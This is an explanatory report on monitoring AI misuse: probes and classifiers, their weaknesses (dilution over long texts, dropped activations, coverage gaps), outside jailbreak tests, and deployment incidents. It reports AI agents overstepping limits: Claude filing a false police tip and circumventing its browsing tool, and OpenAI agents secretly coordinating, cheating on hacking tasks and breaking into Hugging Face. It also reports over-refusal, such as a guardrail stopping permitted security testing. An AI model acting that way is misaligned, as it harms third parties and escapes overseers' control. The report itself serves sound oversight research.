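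The model already computes h, so the probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model being probed.

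The probe produces a score for each token, but the monitor needs one verdict for the whole text. Suppose that harmful tokens score 4, harmless ones score −1, and the monitor flags any text with a combined score above 0. A 20-token message with 10 harmful tokens has a mean score of

(10 × 4 − 10 × 1) / 20 = 1.5,

so the monitor flags it. If the same 10 tokens appear in a text of 1,000, the mean is

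(10 × 4 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.95,

and the text passes, although the harmful passage is exactly the same.

Taking the maximum instead of the mean gives 4 in both cases. But then a single harmless token that scores above 0 is enough to trigger a false alarm, and longer texts are more likely to contain one. If 1 harmless token in 100,000 scores above 0, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens triggers an alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens almost always does.

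An attention probe averages token scores using learned weights. If harmful tokens get 50 times the weight of harmless ones, the 1,000-token text scores (10 × 50 × 4 − 990) / (10 × 50 + 990), or 0.68, and the monitor catches it. With the same 10 harmful tokens in a text of 100,000 tokens, the score falls to −0.98, so attention delays the dilution to longer texts but doesn't prevent it.

A compromise is to average the token scores over every window of 10 consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The harmful passage then scores 4 however long the text is, while a stray token among nine harmless ones scores (4 − 9) / 10 = −0.5.

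### Short training texts and long requests

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into all of these effects. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training texts were short because the activations of very long ones do not fit into the processors' memory. They tested the probes on requests that came with entire code repositories, up to about a million tokens.

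| How the probe combines tokens | Short attack requests missed | Long attack requests missed | Long ordinary requests wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum (one version) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long training texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A developer who tested only short requests would have thought the first four probes were about equally good. On long requests, the mean probe was useless as a guardrail and this maximum probe would have blocked most of the ordinary work. Other versions that took a maximum wrongly flagged between 2% and 44% of long ordinary requests, depending on their design and training. (The long and short attack requests were different ones, so the fall from 8.6% to 3.0% for rolling windows does not mean that length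 makes detection easier.)

Training on long texts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further experiments, and Google drew on their findings for the probes it put into Gemini.

These rates also depend on how Kramár and colleagues weighted different mistakes when setting the thresholds. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on legitimate security work. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how a famous data breach happened. It also missed 26% of conversations in which the harmful purpose became clear only over several messages.

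This choice hurts security workers most. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) recounts how a developer asked Anthropic's coding agent to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. The agent found one before the cyber guardrail stopped the work, and he finished with an open-weight model. Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows people to test systems they own, so this looks like a false positive. The article is one person's account and doesn't identify the Claude model, so it can't show how often this happens.

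### Classifiers trained on a written policy

A text classifier needs many labelled examples, and real requests for weapons instructions are rare. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated the examples from a written policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The constitution lists permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

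A model that has not been trained to refuse writes requests on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and rephrase this text to add variety. The researchers then train smaller Claude models on this data to serve as input and output classifiers. After every token of an answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

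The list of permitted topics matters as much as the list of restricted ones, because it defines what the classifier should allow. A prototype that Sharma and colleagues built for maximum strictness refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to deploy it. For a later version, they expanded the permitted list, added more varied examples and reset the thresholds. This version raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

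The increase of 0.38 percentage points is fairly imprecise because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It was also measured with a policy that covered only chemical weapons. With a broader policy that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusal rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which policy was used.

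### A cheap check before an expensive one

If a probe blocked 0.7% of ordinary requests, nearly all of its blocks would be mistakes, because prohibited requests are so rare. Developers therefore often use a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks everything and sends only the doubtful cases to one that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage then uses a little extra compute, and the user never notices it.

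The savings depend mostly on the first stage. Let the expensive classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. In an intermediate design by Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage was a text classifier at a third of that price, and it sent on about 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange was

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. Making the second stage cheaper would have saved little. In the final design a probe replaced the first stage at practically no cost, and it sent on about 5.5% of traffic:

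0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units.

This is an eighth of the previous cost, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The probe in this design reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training it was awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score after every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that the tokens with the highest scores count most. The probe can then give the shared paragraph a low score without a large penalty, but still receives a large penalty for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not trigger an alarm.

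When the probe marks an exchange as suspicious, a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and the answer together, since an answer may look harmless without the question. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In a trial on real traffic during December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. For every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent 550 to the classifier, and the system would have refused 5.

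| Anthropic's system | Computation, relative to the older design | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from its original classifiers, which is correct if the original rate was 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the older design again for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. The new system also refuses slightly more requests than the cascade without a probe, and its clear advantage over that cascade is that it uses less compute.

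Since the 0.05% includes any correct refusals, the false-positive rate on this traffic can't be higher than about 0.05%. That is a strong result for users, but it doesn't measure the miss rate. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score, the better classifier never runs on it, so the cascade misses at least as many harmful exchanges as the probe does.

Google's version uses two thresholds. Requests with very low scores pass, those with very high scores raise an alarm, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the ones in between. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of requests to Flash produced fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

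A probe and a text classifier might also be less likely to fail together than two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared their monitors' scores on about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to get past the guardrails. The probe's scores agreed less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. This is evidence that the probe's errors are partly separate from the text classifier's, though far from independent. The researchers had also trained this probe to reproduce another text classifier's judgements, so it could have learned that classifier's mistakes.

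The evidence on deliberate evasion is mixed. Anthropic's testers found the newer system much harder to get past than the older one, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### Finding the harmful step in an agent's work

An agent may work for hours on legitimate tasks and do one harmful thing in the middle. A monitor that flags the entire session is of limited use for blocking that step while letting the rest continue. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for this purpose at Reflection AI. It reads one layer of Beam, the company's model with 501 billion weights.

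Their probe has about 350,000 weights of its own and carries a small memory from token to token, so each score can reflect what happened earlier. They trained it on more than 50,000 agent sessions. A language model had divided these into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each as harmful or harmless.

On 6,282 new sessions, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate sample, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that read the text of each chunk and what came before it, caught 72.7%. The probe also wrongly flagged more harmless chunks (10.8%, against 7.2%). The probe detected 94.1% of sessions that contained any harm and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%, so the probe's main advantage was in locating the harmful chunks within a session.

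The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on labels from the same procedure that produced the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 had a written policy and one attempt per chunk.

Alfano and colleagues also checked when the first alarm came in the 2,828 harmful sessions:

| First alarm | Sessions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
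| During it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

The miss rate is 6% for someone who reviews sessions the next day, but closer to 34% for a guardrail that has to stop the first harmful step, because a late alarm then counts as a miss. Some of the early alarms may be false alarms that happened to occur in a harmful session.

With stricter thresholds, set to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, the probe's detection rates fell to 80.2% of harmful sessions and 65.0% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3's rates fell further, to 64.9% and 27.7%.

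### Stopping a request or checking it later

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software for connecting monitors to the program that runs the model. It supports two kinds of probe. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can stop the request, but the model can't produce the next token until the probe finishes. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations in a queue and processes them separately. This adds no delay by default, but the model may finish its answer before the probe reaches the harmful part.

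Alfano and colleagues measured how much releasing each token only after the probe had scored it slowed the model down, with 64 users at once. When the probe shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor, in addition to the four that ran the model, reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

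An inline monitor can also be slow or crash, so the system needs a rule for requests that don't get a verdict. It can fail open, which lets the request continue unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it. If a service handles a million requests a day and its monitor times out on 0.1% of them, failing open lets 1,000 unchecked requests through each day. Failing closed blocks those 1,000 requests, almost all of them legitimate, which is twice as many as Anthropic's system would refuse at a rate of 0.05%. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than an interrupted answer. Undercurrent lets the operator choose for each probe. After five failures in a row, it switches the probe to a mode without a time limit and logs a warning.

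The published miss rate excludes requests that a monitor failed to check, so an inspector needs to know the rule for handling those requests and how often the system has used it. Timeouts may also be more common on long requests or at busy times, which would make the unchecked requests a non-random sample.

Asynchronous monitors have a similar problem when they fall behind. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long to check a token as the model took to produce one. When the software was set to discard whatever didn't fit in the queue, the probe missed about half of the activations. When it was set to keep everything, the model slowed to about half its speed. So a monitor can be switched on for every request and still check only half of the activations. Undercurrent counts what it discards, so users can at least see how much was checked.

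Stopping an answer also takes time. Khatri expects vLLM, a widely used program for running models, to produce at least one more token after the alarm, and a few under heavy load. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a software error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have defeated the classifier until the researchers traced the result to this error, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

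Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so a check run before the next token is generated cannot find it. Finding it requires stored requests, but some business customers have contracts under which Anthropic stores nothing. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on a tool in public testing that looks for such patterns while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

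### Labels, new inputs and new models

A probe can learn only the distinction made in its labels. Alfano and colleagues trained the same probe design twice, once with a label for each chunk and once with a single label for each session. The probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 at identifying harmful requests, and the one trained on session labels scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At identifying harmful sessions, they scored 0.95 and 0.96, respectively.

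Some of the labels are also wrong. Alfano and colleagues read chunks that the probe had flagged but the labelling model had marked harmless. Many of those from harmful sessions did seem harmful, so some of the probe's apparent false alarms were labelling errors. The test also excluded chunks that the labelling model left unlabelled because it could not settle on an answer. The measured rates therefore omit many borderline cases, on which any monitor would probably do worse.

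Performance also changed with the source of the text. At the stricter setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from Reflection AI's synthetic data but 72.7% of those from real deployments, even though its training data included both kinds. On an outside test of single requests, at the looser setting, it caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. Language models that read the text caught slightly fewer harmful requests but raised about half as many false alarms. The probe did better on ordinary programming, where it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions. A hospital couldn't use any one of these figures to predict how often such a monitor would interrupt its IT staff.

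Running a probe requires the model's activations, so a customer who uses a model over the internet can't add a probe or check the developer's. Even someone with full access can easily capture the wrong values. Khatri notes that for some models in vLLM, the obvious way to capture a layer's output returns only part of it. A probe would still produce scores from this partial output, but they would mean little. Undercurrent's release tests therefore compare the captured activations with those from a second program.

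A model update can cause the same kind of failure. The probe's weights w fit the activations of one model version, and further training may change what those activations represent. Khatri lists new model versions, new prompt templates and new subjects as reasons a probe may get worse, and advises against ever using a probe as the only control. Text classifiers are easier to carry over to a new model because they take text as input, and Anthropic has used classifiers built on Haiku 4.5 to guard both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the probe in front of the classifier determines what reaches it, so the developer has to test the two together again after an update.

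## Tests of guardrails by governments and outside evaluators

Most error rates for probes and classifiers come from the companies that built them, which also chose the test cases. Government testers and other outsiders usually pose as attackers instead. They try to get a prohibited answer from a finished product and record whether they succeed and how long it takes.

### What one success proves

If testers get past a guardrail even once, they prove that it did not stop every such request at the time of the test, though the developer may fix the weakness afterwards. If they don't get past it, they have shown only that they did not find a way with the time and access they had. Evaluation awareness can weaken even that conclusion, because the model may have refused more firmly once it recognised the test.

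The rule of three gives a rough idea of how little a clean result is worth. Suppose a team finds bypasses at a constant rate of r per hour of work. The chance of finding none in t hours is e^(−rt), which gives the 95% upper bound

r ≈ 3/t.

If testers spend 40 hours without finding a bypass, the rate at which they would find one could still be 3/40 per hour, or one every 13 hours on average. A hundred equally skilled teams working separately would then find the first one in about 8 minutes on average. Real searches don't have a constant rate, because testers try their best ideas first and learn as they go. Few attackers are as skilled as professional testers, either. Even so, a developer's report that outsiders found no bypass is of little use unless it includes the hours they spent.

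Government testers sometimes get far more access than an attacker would. According to the computer security publication CyberScoop, OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute between May and August 2025 on the guardrails against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the guardrails, versions of the models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers and to Claude at several stages of development.

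A version of the model without guardrails lets testers compare its answers with the ones they extract from the protected product. If testers with this much help fail to get past a guardrail, that is better evidence that it works than a failure by someone with an ordinary account. A success with an ordinary account is more alarming than a success with extra help, because anyone can open an ordinary account.

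### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 frontier systems. The institute attacked the guardrails of some of these systems, and in each one it found a universal jailbreak, which is a bypass that works across a range of malicious requests. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without guardrails.

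The institute found more encouraging results when it tested two systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second system took over 7 hours and required a new bypass. The institute credits such progress to extra layers of protection, including better refusal training, real-time monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of bypasses.

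Seven hours is one working day for an expert, so it would not stop an organised group. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, which makes the obstacle much bigger for them. However, this protection lasts only until someone publishes the bypass, as had evidently happened with the first system. A longer attack also produces more failed attempts that the developer's account enforcement could detect.

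Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the UK AI Security Institute found that progress was very uneven. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. Guardrails against biological misuse were usually much stronger than those against other misuse. Protection also varied within a single category, and some systems answered certain malicious requests even when no one tried to bypass the guardrails. Guardrails on open-weight models were especially weak, because whoever runs the model can remove them and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

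The institute tested whether more capable models are harder to fool by comparing models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of guardrails depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. If that is right, an inspector can't assume that a model's guardrails are good just because the model is capable or because the developer succeeded with an earlier one.

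The time needed to bypass a guardrail is also an incomplete measure of danger, since it does not show whether the model's answer is correct or whether a novice could use it. The institute still sees value in guardrails that eventually fail, because they delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available and give others time to prepare.

### Four platforms and ordinary accounts

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) went further in checking whether the answers were usable. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes covert tests that GAO ran that spring on the four most used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bombing with many victims and the other two to a scenario about attacking the power grid to damage the economy.

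All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's guardrails responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them using what GAO calls common techniques. GAO did not publish those techniques.

The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) describes the procedure in more detail in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. The investigators used individual accounts, some of them paid, and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prompts from published sources, which all four platforms refused, and then used their own. GAO had decided in advance to end a test when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

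To check the results, investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies, looked for the suggested materials and visited some of the suggested places. They did not build anything, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. They assessed whether a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, which is a weaker standard than showing that the attack would succeed.

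GAO ran the test once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). If all four platforms were equally easy to get past, four successes in four runs would imply, with 95% confidence, that such a test succeeds at least 47% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). For any one platform, one success in one run supports a lower bound of only 5%. GAO did not disclose which platform gave which result, so nobody can use the test to rank the companies.

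The information was already available, but GAO found that the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. Measuring that contribution properly would require a comparison group working without AI, and all four of GAO's tests used AI. The UK AI Security Institute has made such a comparison for a biology task. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as non-experts using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably 95%). This result is not direct evidence about bombs or substations, but it makes GAO's judgement more plausible.

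ABC News reports that the four developers told GAO they test their systems continually, use several layers of security, and have improved their models and guardrails since the spring. The improvements may well be real, but only repeating the test on the current products would show whether they are enough.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and told GAO that three fell short of its current policy expectations, a failure rate of 0.9% per response. If failures were independent, a user who received 325 responses would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A user may also be able to assemble a viable plan from answers that are each acceptable under the policy. Grading responses one at a time therefore can't show whether a persistent user can get a plan, which is what GAO wanted to know.

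Some of the guardrails acted too late to stop GAO's investigators from getting the information. One company suspended the covert account after the testing had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether this was a guardrail or an error. Like the late alarms from Reflection AI's probe, these responses might still help an investigation.

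### How often ten chatbots helped

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, and CNN measured how often chatbots help users plan violence, rather than whether a determined person can eventually get that help. Engadget summarises their work in *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues.

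The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses.

These percentages depend on what counts as assistance, which included ChatGPT giving campus maps to a user interested in school violence. A chatbot should not do that for someone who seems to be planning a shooting, but a map is far from the kind of plan that GAO asked a bomb squad commander to assess. The 75% is therefore an estimate of how often guardrails failed to react to an apparent danger, not how often an attacker would get a workable plan. OpenAI objected to the study's method. Engadget reports that OpenAI and Google said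 they had introduced new models since the tests, and that Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem.

Claude did best in this study but still gave GAO's investigators viable information a few months later. The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can refuse most requests in a fixed set of scenarios and still comply when someone keeps trying. ChatGPT and Gemini had helped in more than half of the responses in late 2025 but refused GAO's opening prompts in the spring. Newer models or differences between the prompts could explain this change.

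### Why a miss rate depends on its test cases

In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the test cases were made, so a developer could correctly calculate and publish either figure. With 10 prohibited requests a day, as in the earlier example, the monitor would miss one about every 50 days at the lower rate and more than two a day at the higher rate.

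Running more tests does not solve this problem. Ten thousand cases of the easiest kind would put the miss rate at 0.2%, give or take about 0.1 percentage points. That margin covers only the luck of the draw among cases of that kind. Suppose that a share q of the prohibited requests in actual use resembles the hardest kind and the rest resemble the easiest. Then

miss rate in use = 0.2% × (1 − q) + 23% × q.

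If q is 10%, the miss rate is about 2.5%, twelve times the rate for the easy cases. Developers rarely know q, and it is likely to rise as attackers learn which requests get through.

In earlier work on deliberate underperformance, the UK AI Security Institute compared probes with monitors that read a model's answers and chain of thought. On small models, probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the text-based monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. When a larger model used tools to carry out a more complex task, both kinds became less accurate. One possible reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, which monitors misclassify as deliberate.

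Models trained to underperform by imitating weaker models were harder to catch than models simply told to underperform. Telling a model to underperform is the easier way to make test cases, so a developer who relied on it would probably publish a miss rate that is too low.

This can happen without any intention to mislead. A company that generates training examples from its written policy can easily generate test examples the same way, so the monitor is tested on cases that resemble its training data. Reflection AI's probe, which caught a much larger share of harmful sessions in synthetic data than in real deployments, may be an example. A published miss rate should come with an account of who made the test cases, how they made them, and whether they had seen the monitor's earlier mistakes. If there are several sets of cases, the worst result is more useful than the average for judging resistance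 to attackers, because they will look for the cases the monitor misses.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders with access only to a product can't easily learn how its developer made its test cases. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

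OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is a large change from the week or so that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also lets evaluators find different kinds of failures. Nobody testing Claude through a public account could have found that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms. An evaluator with an employee's access might have found this in the configuration or the logs, although the gap lasted eleven months while employees had that access.

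Unlike a bank examiner, whose powers come from the law, METR relies on Anthropic for access. The agreed scope at OpenAI similarly limits what an assessor can conclude, because finding nothing wrong within it gives no evidence about what lies outside. Redactions are less of a problem if the report indicates where they are and whether they affect the conclusions. A delay can make findings out of date, since developers change their models and guardrails every few months. GAO's results took about half a year to appear, and by then all four companies could reply that their products had changed.

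## Monitoring records and incidents from systems in use

A company that monitors its own AI systems has records of what they did when no outsider was testing them. These records show ordinary work, occasional failures and how the people on duty reacted. But they don't come with a complete list of the failures, as an experiment with planted flaws would, so an unnoticed failure looks the same as a session in which nothing went wrong.

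### Five months of OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described five months of monitoring the coding agents its employees use. The monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. It reviewed each session after it had ended, so it could report harmful actions but not prevent them.

If the total was 20 million sessions, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. The rate could be low because the agents rarely misbehave or because the monitor misses most misbehavior, and the numbers OpenAI published are consistent with both. If all 1,000 alerts were correct, there were about 1,050 problems in those five months at a miss rate of 5%, and 20,000 at a miss rate of 95%.

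OpenAI also compared the alerts with problems that employees had reported themselves, and the two agreed. This suggests that the monitor misses very little only if the problems employees report are no easier for it to detect than other problems. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake, provided the marked fish are no easier to catch than the others.

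Employees are most likely to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, such as an agent deleting their files, which is also the easiest kind for a monitor to flag. Suppose there were 1,000 problems, 200 conspicuous and 800 subtle. The monitor flags all the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and employees report 50 of the conspicuous ones. The monitor has then flagged every reported problem but missed 720 of the 1,000. Small numbers of reports add to the uncertainty. If employees reported only 20 problems and the monitor had flagged them all, the rule of three would give only an upper limit of about 15% on its miss rate for such problems.

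Reading a random sample of the sessions without alerts would give a better estimate. To support the claim that fewer than 1,000 of the 20 million sessions contain a missed problem, however, reviewers would have to read 60,000 sessions without finding a missed problem, which would take 10,000 hours at ten minutes each.

All of this applies only to sessions that the monitor reads. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) estimated for METR that on 21 July, 75–94% of agents' traffic through OpenAI's programming interface and 99.2% of traffic from Codex, its coding tool, was eligible for monitoring. Gaps in coverage tend to be in unusual places, such as the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off. OpenAI's most dangerous agents were running in another such place that summer.

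monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that evaluators working inside a company test its claims about monitoring separately. One claim is that monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally, and another is that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue. Evaluators would also check whether anyone should trust the monitor itself, since developers often build monitors from their own internal models. OpenAI's March figures don't establish any of these claims, though they do show that monitoring tens of millions of sessions is feasible.

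### From coverage to action

A monitor prevents harm only if several things happen in order. The system has to pass the activity to the monitor (coverage), and the monitor has to flag it (detection). Someone has to read the alert and understand the problem (review). A person with enough authority then has to choose a response (decision), which has to take effect early enough to help (action). If each step succeeds 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds in

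0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of cases.

Nearly a quarter of harmful events would get through, even though each step looks reliable when measured alone. The published miss rates for probes and classifiers measure only detection.

A classifier can block text automatically, without anyone reviewing the alert first. Developers usually involve people when a mistaken response would have serious consequences, such as stopping a large experiment or calling the police. They may also keep logs that no monitor has examined. These logs can't prevent harm, but investigators can use them later to work out what happened.

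### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model submitted a false tip about a homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. Anthropic found it about two months later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay unacceptable and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

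Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this and similar cases into four kinds: Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server without permission, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

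Detection failed in the Philadelphia incident. Anthropic had a record of the session and could reconstruct what the model had done, but nobody recognised the problem in time. Even a review the next day might have been too late, since detectives could have acted on the tip within hours. The handling of spam at the receiving end, which Anthropic did not control, limited the harm.

Anthropic had already found that a search of old records can easily miss incidents. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says an AI agent found these three by searching about 141,000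 transcripts. The search overlooked a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and the transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four known incidents is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, even if those four are typical of the incidents in the transcripts. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the search, and Claude never reviewed any incident that the initial scan missed. The result is still much stronger evidence than the July search, mainly because it covered many more transcripts.

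Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier. If a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its testing environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay that kept the earlier reviews from preventing incidents. But it would not necessarily have stopped the false tip, because Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be visiting web pages. A monitor for that case has to assess what a form is for and whether submitting it could hurt someone.

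### The attack on Hugging Face

The Philadelphia case involved one model and one form, but in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing unreleased models and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off the guardrails that protect its public products, as developers often do to measure a model's full abilities. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some broke into Hugging Face's systems to help them cheat.

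*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated through an improvised message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the dates:

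| Date in 2026 | Signal | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July alerts |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that they did not have to stop the run |
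| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared internal service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and fixed known weaknesses |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts | Responders stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

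The tests had resumed on 7 July, and the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. A monitor had alerted OpenAI two weeks before the attack, and reviewers had correctly identified where the activity came from. The response failed first when the run was allowed to continue, and again after the alert of 5 July, when OpenAI repaired the service without understanding that the agents were cooperating. The agents had built a new message board by 8 July.

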